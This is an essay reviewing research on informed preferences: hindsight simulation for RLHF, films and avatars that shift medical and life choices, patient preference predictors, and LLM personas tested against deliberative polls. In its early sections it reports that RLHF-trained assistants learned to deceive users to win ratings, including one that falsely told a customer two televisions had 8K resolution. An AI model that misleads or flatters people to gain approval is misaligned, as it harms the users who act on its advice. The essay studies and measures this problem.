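In ordinary RLHF, raters judge advice before seeing its consequences, so their ratings depend on what they expect to happen, which the advice itself has just influenced. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. The chatbot learns to invent or exaggerate good features and to omit or play down bad ones.

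To see how this works, suppose that a good first year in the job is worth 10 points to the applicant, a bad one is worth −10, and declining is worth 0. The real chance of a good year is 40 percent. The chatbot can give a rosy answer or an honest one:

| | Rosy answer | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good year, as the applicant now sees it | 90% | 40% |
| The applicant's decision | Accept | Decline |
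| Value the applicant expects after the conversation | 8 | 0 |
| Expected value at the real chance | −2 | 0 |

An applicant who rates the conversation right away will prefer the rosy answer, and training on those ratings will produce more answers like it. If the applicant first saw how the year turned out, the honest answer would be rated higher on average.

Liang and colleagues instead propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The assistant gives advice, and a real or simulated user decides what to do. A *world model*, which in their experiments is a language model, then simulates the outcome of the decision. The evaluator rates the advice only after seeing this outcome.

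They define two values to explain the difference:

foresight value = E[U(s, z, θ)], with s drawn from the person's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U(s, z, θ)], with s drawn from the world model

Here, s is the state of the world, including facts the person can't see, z is the person's state of mind after the conversation, and θ is what the person wants. U is the utility they can expect from then on, and E means the average over possible states of the world. In the table, the rosy answer has a foresight value of 8 and a hindsight value of −2, provided that the world model uses the real chance.

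Liang and colleagues leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt. Otherwise, an assistant that wrote "the trains are very reliable" might lead the world model to simulate reliable trains, and the assistant would again benefit from the claim. The conversation can still affect the outcome by changing what the person decides to do, as advice should.

Hiding the conversation removes an incentive to mislead, because the assistant can't skew the world model's forecasts in its own favor, but those forecasts may still be wrong. If the world model put the chance of a good year at 45 percent, accepting would be worth −1, and training would still favor the honest answer. If it put the chance at 60 percent, accepting would be worth 2, and training would favor the rosy answer.

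The simulation also has to cover enough time. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops at step N, its estimate of the difference in utility between two ways of advising someone is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. Suppose each step is a month, γ is 0.9, and the applicant's monthly reward lies between 0 and 1, so that the difference can't exceed 10 points. A simulation that ends at month 6 could be off by 4.8 points, and one that ends at month 24 by 0.7. If the applicant minds the commute more every winter, the sixth month won't show it.

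### Televisions, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues trained two language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as assistants to advise people on purchases in an online marketplace, on restaurants, and on online courses. The assistant was given a table describing three options by price and eight features, such as screen resolution for a television. The user couldn't see the features and had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the users, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings, with about 11,000 comparisons for each setting.

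They scored the user's decision 0 for choosing nothing and −1 for choosing an option that lacked the feature the user needed. If the option had the feature, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when a suitable television cost $1,000 scored 0.8.

Under ordinary RLHF, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. In the marketplace, Llama-2-7B trained with one standard method ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 and an average utility of −0.71, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Since utility is below 0 only when a user makes an unsuitable purchase, at least 71 percent of these simulated users must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. In one example, the assistant told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two televisions had it, although none of them did.

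When the evaluator first saw limited information about the outcome, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. Using Llama-2-7B itself as the world model still produced a positive utility of 0.12, which supports the claim that the simulation needn't be very accurate. The pattern was similar for restaurants and courses. Hindsight training in the marketplace also raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on an unrelated set of tests for made-up information from 44 to 50 percent, compared with 43 percent after ordinary RLHF.

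They then tested two versions of the shopping assistant on 200 people, half of whom used each. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the item.

| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
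| Rating straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants were about equally pleased with both assistants at first, so a company that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. But the experiment was a favorable case because participants learned facts from the product table rather than a forecast, and it is much easier to establish whether a television has 8K resolution than how the applicant will feel about the train in February. People who bought nothing received no further information, so if training works the same way, an assistant that talks someone out of a good purchase may never get a bad rating for it.

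Hindsight simulation also makes only instrumental corrections. The wants, θ, are the same in both definitions, and the study's participants got their wants from the instructions. For the applicant, the method could correct the belief that evenings will stay free, but it treats the attraction to a high salary as given. A real person might start to want something different while watching a simulated sixth month, but the definitions don't allow for that. Medical researchers have found that even a short film can substantially change what people say they want.

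### Films of a future illness

People planning their care in case they develop dementia have to imagine a condition they may know only from descriptions. In *Video decision support tool for advance care planning in dementia*, Volandes, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2009) read such a description to 200 patients aged 65 or over at clinics in the Boston area. It explained that people with advanced dementia can't communicate understandably, walk without help or feed themselves. Then 94 of the patients watched a two-minute film of a woman with the disease. She doesn't respond when others try to talk to her, and she is pushed in a wheelchair and fed pureed food.

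The patients then chose among three kinds of care. Life-prolonging care included everything a modern hospital offers, limited care included antibiotics and hospital admission but no resuscitation, and comfort care only relieved symptoms. Of those who had heard only the description, 64 percent chose comfort care and 14 percent chose life-prolonging care, compared with 86 percent and 4 percent of those who had also seen the film. Six weeks later, the researchers reached 178 of the patients and asked again. In the group without the film, 29 percent changed their answer, compared with 6 percent in the film group.

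Brandt's account would predict these results if the film supplied something that words had left out, but other explanations are possible. The film group also knew more facts afterwards, averaging 4.5 correct answers out of 5 compared with 3.8, so some of the effect may have come from ordinary learning. The film had the same narration as the spoken description, so its viewers seem to have heard the facts twice. Angelo Volandes, who shot and edited the film, was also one of the two interviewers and made all the follow-up calls. He knew who had seen the film, and some of its viewers may have felt awkward about changing their minds.

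Other trials have found effects of very different sizes. *Advance Care Planning in Patients with Primary Malignant Brain Tumors*, a review, describes a trial with 50 patients in which 91 percent of those who saw a film chose comfort care, compared with 22 percent of those who heard only a description. The reviewers criticize its small sample and unblinded assessors. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* summarizes a larger trial with 246 heart failure patients. In that trial, 68 percent of the film group would forgo resuscitation, compared with 35 percent of the others, but the film group also received a planning checklist. *Death in the Digital Age* reports that when Volandes and colleagues repeated the dementia comparison with 76 people at rural clinics, comfort care was only slightly more popular among those who saw the film.

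*Digital Decision Aids to Support Decision-Making in Palliative and End-of-Life Dementia Care*, another review, concludes from three of Volandes's studies that films can help older patients make informed and stable decisions. But these studies tested only one view of the disease, so we can't infer from them what patients would have chosen after an equally truthful film that showed something else.

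In *Advance directives for future dementia can be modified by a brief video*, Volhard, Jessen and colleagues (2018) asked 185 women in and around Bonn to imagine having advanced dementia and to rate, from 0 to 4, how likely they would be to want treatment in five medical emergencies. The women then watched one of two six-and-a-half-minute films. Both used scenes from the same documentary about a woman with dementia. One showed everyday situations she could no longer manage, while her relatives talked about the abilities she had lost. The other showed her doing things she could still do.

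Afterwards, the women who had seen the more positive film were more willing to accept treatment. The difference was 0.45 standard deviations, which would make the average viewer of the positive film more willing than about two thirds of those who saw the negative one. It was statistically significant only for antibiotics against pneumonia and surgery on a dangerous aneurysm, the two treatments that usually lead to full recovery, and not for tube feeding, chemotherapy or being kept alive in a coma.

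Velleman had objected that different accurate representations of the same facts can affect desire differently, and this experiment is an example. Either film could pass as "informing" the viewer. Volhard and colleagues think the positive film reduced a bias, since people tend to see only the losses that dementia brings, and patients often adapt to their condition. They may well be right, but the ratings would look the same if the positive film had made people too hopeful. There was no group without a film, so we also don't know which film changed more minds. The researchers didn't check how long the difference lasted.

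### Talking to an older self

People learn something about dementia from films about it, but they learn very little from a photograph of what they might look like at 65, because they already know they'll grow old. If the photograph changes how much they save, that is probably mostly because it is vivid.

Hal Hershfield and other researchers have tested this with age-progressed images. *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024), which Hershfield co-wrote, summarizes the results. People who saw realistic renderings of their older selves in virtual reality became more willing to wait for a later payment. College students who saw such avatars several times a day allocated more money to savings. In another study, bank customers who saw images of their future selves were 16 percent more likely to contribute to a retirement account, so for every 1,000 customers who would have contributed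 anyway, the images would have added about 160.

There is less evidence about how long such effects last. Convicted offenders who had talked with an aged avatar of themselves drank and overspent less a week later. A pilot study that tested a smartphone app on first-year students found trends toward thinking more about the future after three months, but their commitment to goals fell at first.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues replaced the image with a conversation. Participants aged 18 to 30 described their lives and what they hoped to have achieved by 60. A language model turned this into the memories of a 60-year-old, and participants chatted with the resulting character for 10 to 30 minutes, with a photograph of themselves, edited to look older, shown beside the chat. Of the 344 people in the final sample, 73 had this conversation. The rest chatted with an ordinary assistant, only described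 their lives, or did neither.

The main outcome was *future self-continuity*, a person's sense of connection with their future self. On a seven-point scale, it rose by 0.42 points after the conversation, compared with 0.22 after the questionnaire alone and not at all in the group that did neither. Anxiety fell by 0.68 points, compared with 0.04 after the questionnaire. But participants didn't become significantly more inclined to consider future consequences or to reflect on themselves. The researchers measured everything on the same day and didn't ask participants to choose anything.

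The character gave a very encouraging account of the future. Its instructions described a "successful" person in the career the participant had named, who had experienced what the participant hoped for. If the applicant talked to such a character about the job, they would hear how well it had gone. This could make them feel more connected to their future self while giving them a less accurate idea of the future.

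In *Future You*, a follow-up study with 92 people, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared text, a clone of the participant's voice, and a talking avatar with the participant's aged face. All three increased future self-continuity more than a neutral voice did. They didn't differ significantly from one another, though with 23 people per group the study could have detected only a large difference. Participants who found the conversation more persuasive also reported larger gains. The format did affect the topics, with about 53 percent of messages in the text version concerning careers, business and advice, while the avatar group most often discussed life and the future in general. A developer who chooses between text and an avatar may therefore unintentionally affect whether users hear more about their careers or about the rest of their lives.

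In Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues' *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), 192 people aged 18 to 28 each brought a real decision between two options, such as law school or medical school. Some talked to an avatar of themselves thirty years after choosing one of the options. Others talked to two avatars, one for each option. A third group talked to those two and to a third avatar, which had chosen an alternative that the system invented from the participant's goals. The control group just thought about the decision for as long as they liked.

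| What participants saw | Change measured | Avatar group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A only | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Option B only | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Both options | Moved to either | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Both, plus an invented option C | Chose C | 20.0% | 2.7% |

A single avatar seems to have attracted people to its own option, but the evidence is weak. The first row compares about 7 of 38 people with 3 of 37. The first two differences did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the other two did. The fourth row probably exaggerates the avatar's effect, because nobody had suggested option C to the control group. To learn whether the avatar mattered, researchers would have to mention option C to some participants in a plain sentence instead of through an avatar.

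It is also hard to tell whether the people who changed their minds after meeting both avatars made better decisions. They had spent at least seven minutes on the decision, while the control group could move on at once. Across the experiment, participants who changed their decision reported weaker intentions to follow through. Every avatar also described a life that had turned out well, because the researchers wanted to present the best realistic version of each path without ranking them. An applicant who met two contented people nearly sixty years old, one who had taken the job and one who hadn't, would learn that either choice can lead to a good life, but not how often each one does.

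### A known fact that finally counts, or one that counts too much

People who think vivid presentation corrects preferences can appeal to Sidgwick's requirement that we imagine consequences as well as foresee them. An applicant who has never pictured the commute will probably give it too little weight, and a film of the platform could correct that.

The opposing view is that a film gives extra weight to whatever it shows. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to some factors while ignoring others. People also underestimate how well they will cope with setbacks. A film of the worst part of the commute could increase both errors, because it keeps the viewer's attention on the platform and doesn't show anyone getting used to the commute.

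A change of mind can't settle which view is right. Suppose the salary is worth 6 points to the applicant, declining is worth 0, and a film doubles the weight that the applicant gives to the commute:

| | Real cost of the commute | Weight before the film | Weight after the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film corrects | 8 | ½ | 1 |
| The film distorts | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In both cases, accepting seems worth 6 − 4 = 2 points before the film and 6 − 8 = −2 points afterwards, so the applicant first accepts and then declines. The film prevents a mistake in the first case and causes one in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires a normative assumption about the right weight.

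Volandes and colleagues think stable preferences reflect patients' values more accurately. Stability suggests that the film group's answers weren't random, but a disturbing image can also stay in someone's memory for six weeks. The viewers of Volhard's two films might have held on to opposite preferences just as firmly.

It is more useful to know whether vivid material affects people who already know the facts. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories about their own lives in a possible future. Language models first drafted an opening and a plot from each participant's answers about their circumstances. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story had the participant wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the other, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's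 daily life. As participants continued the story, the system suggested short phrases that they could accept or ignore.

Writing made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same issue did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in the two experiments. The increase in policy support varied much more, from 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security to 0.16 for science funding. For science funding, the difference from people who had written about an unrelated topic wasn't significant.

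Participants who said they were already fairly familiar with science funding hardly changed their views on the policy, while the less familiar moved by 0.32 standard deviations compared with readers of the expert's story. This suggests that the exercise worked partly by telling people something new. If it had mainly given more weight to facts people already knew, the familiar participants should have moved too. But familiar participants did move in the satellite experiment, and people who know an issue well may have firmer opinions about it. The expert's story, about a girl whose cancer was cured, also had different content, so the comparison doesn't test vividness alone.

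Ashkinaze and colleagues stopped the system from attributing thoughts or feelings to the participant. Across 23,496 exchanges, the system mostly contributed concrete details, and the participants supplied the first-person perspective and the emotion. So the reactions were largely the participants' own, but the researchers had chosen the misfortune that prompted them.

### What a balanced design would need

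At a minimum, a balanced design would present every option in the same medium, for the same length of time and in random order. It would show bad outcomes as well as good ones, roughly as often as they really happen. One comparison group would get the same facts in plain words, with as much time and as many repetitions, so that researchers could separate the effect of vividness from the effects of information and reflection. Researchers would also need to ask again weeks later. None of these experiments met all of these conditions, and most showed each person only one side:

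| Experiment | What each person saw | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, study with people | The outcome of a purchase | The outcome of not buying |
| Volandes and colleagues | Abilities lost to dementia | Remaining abilities, and the treatments themselves |
| Volhard and colleagues | Lost or remaining abilities | The other film |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | A hoped-for life at 60 | A life that disappointed |
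| Poonsiriwong and colleagues, two avatars | Both options, going well | Either option going badly |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Harm from a cut or an attack | Other uses for the money |

Poonsiriwong and colleagues' version with two avatars comes closest, because it treated both options the same way. Volhard and colleagues could have run another good test with the films they already had, by showing both to a third group, with half the group seeing them in each order. That could have shown whether people settled on one view or kept the view of whichever film they saw last.

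Hindsight simulation suggests a way to handle the proportions. Its world model samples outcomes according to their estimated probabilities, so nobody has to pick a representative scene. A developer could simulate an applicant's life six months later, twenty times if they take the job and twenty times if they decline it. If about eight of the first twenty went well, the applicant would see roughly the 40 percent chance from the earlier example instead of one happy or miserable commuter. The developer would still need to check the world model's estimates against former employees' reports.

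Treating the options equally is harder than giving them equal screen time. A crowded train or a wet platform is much easier to film than a savings account or the relief of no longer worrying about rent. An applicant who watched forty perfectly proportioned films might still understand the commute better than the money.

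## Simulated deliberation tested against real people

Few applicants would watch forty films about one job offer, but a developer can give an AI persona of the applicant any amount of material and treat its revised answer as a forecast of the applicant's informed view.

Developers build personas in several ways. The simplest is to briefly describe the person in the prompt, giving their age, job, region and political party, and instruct the model to answer as that person would. A richer prompt contains a long interview transcript or the person's answers to hundreds of survey questions, and researchers often call the result a *digital twin*. Developers can also *fine-tune* the model, or train it further, on text the person wrote. With all of these methods, the model fills gaps in the personal material from its general training.

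To simulate deliberation, the developer asks the persona a question, adds a briefing or a discussion to the prompt, and asks again. Suppose a job applicant would accept an offer today but decline it after learning how often the train to work is late. If the persona accepts the offer both times, it predicts the applicant's present answer correctly but gets the informed answer wrong. No test of present answers alone would catch this error, so researchers need to check whether personas' answers change when real people's answers do, and in the same direction.

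### The case for predicting informed judgments

A kidney transplant surgeon told the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg about a call that woke him at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, and he had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to review their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes an AI system that would predict what such a surgeon would decide if he were informed, rational and impartial.

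They take the idea from Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that most Americans knew little about the death penalty and would reject it if they knew more. Their plan starts with surveys about which features of patients should affect who gets a kidney. In early results, the vast majority said that race, religion and wealth should not matter, and almost everyone said that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should. Researchers then present pairs of patients in which the relevant features conflict, record each participant's choices, and train a model to predict them.

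The next step is to correct the model for three kinds of error. To measure the effect of ignorance, researchers give participants amounts of information ranging from none to a lot and compare their judgments. For confusion, they vary the number of features that participants have to consider at once. For bias, they leave out the features that participants themselves reject and check whether a remaining feature, such as postcode, acts as a proxy for race or wealth. Suppose that 80 percent of participants choose the younger patient when they know only the patients' ages, but 40 percent do so when they also learn that the older patient would live longer with the kidney. The system would then predict that a surgeon who had looked only at the ages would probably choose differently with the full charts.

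This is an attractive version of the informed-desire procedure because people supply both the standard for what counts as an error and the measurements. The surgeon also makes the final decision. A prediction that disagrees with the surgeon's choice is only a reason to stop and think, or to ask a colleague if there is time. A system could be wrong fairly often and still be useful in this role. But the system corrects for a surgeon's ignorance based on how information affected the survey participants, and the surgeon may respond differently. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they have not tested all of these methods.

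Some patients can't reconsider anything, such as S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whom Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would have wanted doctors to continue feeding her by tube. In many countries, relatives are supposed to choose as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into a factual part (what the patient would have decided) and a normative part (that doctors should act on it). Earp and colleagues report that when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives' guesses about what the patient would have decided are only slightly better than chance, even under ideal research conditions.

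Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed predicting the patient's choice from the choices of people with similar characteristics, such as age, gender and religion. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* notes that they argued for the method's accuracy in terms of an "average person". S may not be average, so Earp and colleagues would fine-tune a language model on her own emails, social media posts, health records and past treatment decisions. Ideally, they would also train it on answers she had given, while healthy, to questions about hypothetical illnesses. People could refuse to have such a predictor or could exclude particular sources.

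Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that by April 2026 the team had not completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. They find encouragement in a related system by other researchers, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). That system used data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants and predicted preferences with up to 70.6 percent accuracy, at least as good as typical estimates of relatives' accuracy. Researchers can't check a prediction with a patient who has lost the ability to decide, so they usually test these systems by asking people who still have that ability about hypothetical treatments.

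This test measures people's present answers, which can be badly informed. In Volandes and colleagues' trial, for example, people who saw a film of advanced dementia as well as hearing a description were more likely to choose comfort care than people who only heard the description. A predictor trained on the second group would learn their less informed answers, however accurately it predicted them. According to a blog post published by the BMJ, another group of developers faced the same problem when they had to decide whether their system should predict the resuscitation decision a patient had on record or the one the patient would have wanted.

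### How well twins match single people

The best-known twins come from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built personas of over 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. People don't always give the same answers when asked again two weeks later, so the researchers divided each persona's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80 percent of their answers and the persona matches 69 percent, the persona scores 0.86. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the average score on a large American social survey was 0.83 with the interview alone, 0.86 with survey answers added, and 0.74 with only demographic facts. The average score on games involving money was 0.66.

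The public dataset Twin-2K-500 contains over 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes the usual test, in which a model reads a person's answers to 500 questions and predicts their answers to 88 others. The original digital twins, as these simulations are called, were right 71.7 percent of the time, about 88 percent as often as the people repeated their own answers when asked again. But *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects that researchers looked for.

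Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, show how little of this accuracy may come from knowing the individual. They invited people from the same dataset to 19 new studies and gave their twins the same questions, with 164 measured outcomes in all. They also tried giving the model less information:

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
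|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, only random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. An answer that is off by one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers have twins that also give higher answers.

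Personal data improved the correlation but barely improved accuracy. Suppose two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model that knows only their demographics might answer 3 for both. Given their full histories, it might answer 3 and 5. The second pair puts the two people in the right order, but each answer is still off by one.

Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. Nearly everyone wants more pay and a shorter commute, so answers from a persona of almost anyone would correlate well with the applicant's across a list of such questions. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, which is closer to what an adviser needs to know about the applicant.

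The twins' answers were also closer to the model's default opinions than to the real people's answers. On average, a twin's answer was 0.252 of the scale away from the person's, but only 0.175 away from the answer the model gave with no persona. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns of a similar problem in personality questionnaires, where a model can get a low average error by staying near the population average. Better models didn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried several, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation they got from any setup was 0.232.

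They also found that, on questions with correct answers, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge where the people did not. This is a particular problem for simulated deliberation, because a developer who wants to test how a fact would affect the applicant's wishes needs a persona that starts without the fact. If the persona's answers already reflect the usual research on commuting, briefing it may change nothing, and the developer might conclude that the applicant would still want the job after learning of the research.

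High scores for twins are therefore evidence about the answers people give on the spot, and fairly weak evidence about what distinguishes one person from another. They don't show whether a twin would revise an answer as the person it simulates would.

### Deliberative polls as a benchmark

To test simulated changes of opinion, researchers need records of real people answering the same questions before and after learning about an issue. Deliberative polls, a method introduced by the political scientist James Fishkin, provide these records. Organizers survey a representative sample of the public, give the participants balanced information, have them discuss it in small groups, and survey them again.

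Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that deliberative polls are defended as showing what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the question. This is close to an informed-desire account for a whole population. They also stress that opinions depend on the procedure used to elicit them, and that the organizers of a deliberative poll choose the options in advance. A poll can therefore show what its participants concluded under one reasonable procedure, and a simulation of that procedure should reach roughly the same result.

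### Debates that end the same way without debaters

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) first checked whether personas start with opinions that match real people's. They used 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a written life story. The personas chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys, such as whether the government should put the environment or economic growth first.

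With GPT-6-sol, the main model, the share of personas choosing a position differed from the real public's share by 31 percentage points on average. For example, all of the personas preferred more flexible work for parents to a higher cap on parental-leave benefits, compared with 61 percent of real respondents. In 110 comparisons, the surveys showed one demographic group favoring a position more than another. The personas got the direction right in 49 of these and reversed it in 51. The other five models were off by 23 to 31 points. Personas with only four demographic facts were off by 30 points, so adding life stories made no difference on average.

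Jang and colleagues then had the personas debate for three rounds in groups of six, with three on each side. After each round, every persona privately chose a position again. The debates looked healthy. The personas answered one another's points, and each gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in its first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate. In GPT-6-sol's balanced groups, nearly half changed sides.

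To test whether the other debaters had caused these changes, the researchers repeated the debates as *sealed monologues*, in which each persona spoke the same number of times but saw only its own earlier turns. The groups' final positions were nearly the same as in the debates. For GPT-6-sol, the average number of personas out of six who ended on a given side differed by 0.15 or less on five of the seven questions tested. The largest difference was 0.55, on the only question that had really divided the personas in the first survey. Across the six models, 41 to 50 percent of personas changed sides in debates and 39 to 44 percent in monologues.

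The other debaters had some effect, because individual rooms differed more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue. But much of the movement seems to have come from drift toward the models' default answers. On six of the seven questions, groups finished close together whether they started unanimous on either side or evenly split, and they finished on the side that most personas had chosen in the first survey. If a persona of the applicant came to reject the job through this kind of drift, its final view would reflect the model's developers more than the applicant.

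In one version, the first-round prompt included a sentence telling the persona which side it supported, and fewer personas changed sides. With GPT-6-sol, the share that did so fell from about half to 1 percent or less. In the other models it fell from between 40 and 50 percent to between 1 and 27 percent. The effect seems to come from the persona's own earlier contributions, because hiding them when asking for its position restored much of the movement. A developer could therefore make the same simulated applicant more or less likely to change sides without adding any fact about the job.

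The transcripts did not reveal this. Two other language models rated the debates for the quality of reasons, respect for others and concern for the common good. The monologues scored at least as well as ordinary debates on all three measures, and debates in which nobody changed sides did so on all but concern for the common good.

### The Shin-Kori reactors

Jang and colleagues also had a real deliberation to compare with, a 2017 South Korean citizens' panel on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session.

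The researchers built 498 personas from real respondents' records in the first survey, choosing them to match the panel's sex, age and initial opinions. The prompt gave each persona's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The personas answered, read short summaries of both sides, answered again, and debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favor of resuming construction, among those who chose a side:

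| | Before information | After information | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

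The real panel favored resuming construction throughout, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. The second column shows why researchers should compare changes in opinion as well as final answers. After the information stage, Qwen's personas were only 2 points from the real panel, but they had moved 28 points against the reactors and the real panel had moved slightly in favor of them.

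Telling the personas which side their real counterparts had taken brought the final figures to 43 to 54 percent, closer to the panel's, mostly because the personas adopted the side they were given. Of the personas given this information, 30 to 49 percent had chosen differently after reading the summaries, and 88 to 100 percent of those ended up on the side they were told.

The researchers also showed personas an argument against their position and varied only its supposed source. With GPT-6-sol, 18 percent of personas switched sides when the argument came from another participant, 34 percent when it came from an expert, and 93 percent when the prompt presented it as the persona's own previous statement. There is no matching experiment with the panelists, who may also have trusted experts more than one another. Still, personas that switch most often when an argument is presented as their own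 are a poor guide to how that argument would affect a person.

The table's comparison with the real panel is inexact because it leaves out undecided people, who made up 35.8 percent of the panel at the first survey and 3.3 percent at the last. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 percent, and support for halting from about 28 to 39 percent. The panel figures in the table are nearly constant even though many people made up their minds. The main simulation couldn't show this change because it forced every persona to choose. When Jang and colleagues added an undecided option, the models left between 11 and 67 percent of personas undecided at the start.

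The personas also had a much more limited deliberation than the panel. They read two paragraphs and spoke three times, while the panelists had expert presentations, question-and-answer sessions, moderators and three days together. This difference may explain some of the mismatch, but it can't explain why five of the six models were significantly wrong before they received any information, or why monologues produced much the same results as debates. The organizers released individual records only from the first survey, so nobody can check whether a particular panelist's persona changed as the panelist did.

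### America in One Room

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used a deliberative poll that recorded each participant's answers before and after deliberation. The poll, America in One Room, brought together 526 registered voters in 2019 to discuss immigration, healthcare, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Wali and Tayyab made a persona of each voter from 13 facts, including party, age, race, education and income. The personas answered 72 survey questions, then answered them again with a balanced briefing in the prompt. The main results concern five statements about supporters of the other party, each rated from 0 to 10.

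Four of the statements are critical, such as "They just don't know enough." The fifth is charitable and grants that the other side has good reasons. Wali and Tayyab averaged all five as they stood, so agreeing more with the charitable statement counted as becoming more hostile. The last column corrects this by reversing that statement, for the cases where they give results by statement:

| | Personas | Reported change in hostility | With the charitable statement reversed |
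|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | −0.21 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 | +0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 | −1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 | – |

People became less hostile after deliberating, but GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile and DeepSeek's hardly changed. Wali and Tayyab describe the other three models as moving in the right direction but five to seven times too far. The corrected figures show Gemini moving only about twice as far as people did, because people had become much more willing to grant that their opponents had good reasons. GPT-5.1's error remains under both scoring methods.

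Wali and Tayyab call their diagnosis *self-sycophancy*. They argue that the model follows its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing, much as chatbots often agree with whatever their users seem to believe. Their best evidence comes from naming the parties. After the same briefing, GPT-5.1's personas became slightly more negative about the opposing party (+0.24) and much less negative about their own (−1.09), as a caricature of a partisan would.

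The diagnosis fits Gemini less well. Its personas became less negative about the opposing party (−0.34) and more negative about their own (+0.42). Wali and Tayyab interpret this as a stereotype of loyalty to one's own party, but on a plain reading of the scale it looks like the reverse. Party labels still influenced Gemini. When the researchers relabeled Democratic personas as Republican and changed nothing else, the average drop in hostility grew from 1.49 to 1.87 points.

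In another test, the personas read articles about pasta, gardening and chess instead of the political briefing. Hostility fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Because GPT-5.1's hostility had risen after the political briefing, this supports the claim that political content triggers it. It also means that more than half of Gemini's apparent response to balanced information could have come from reading anything. As with Jang and colleagues' monologues, the personas changed their answers even without the supposed cause of the change.

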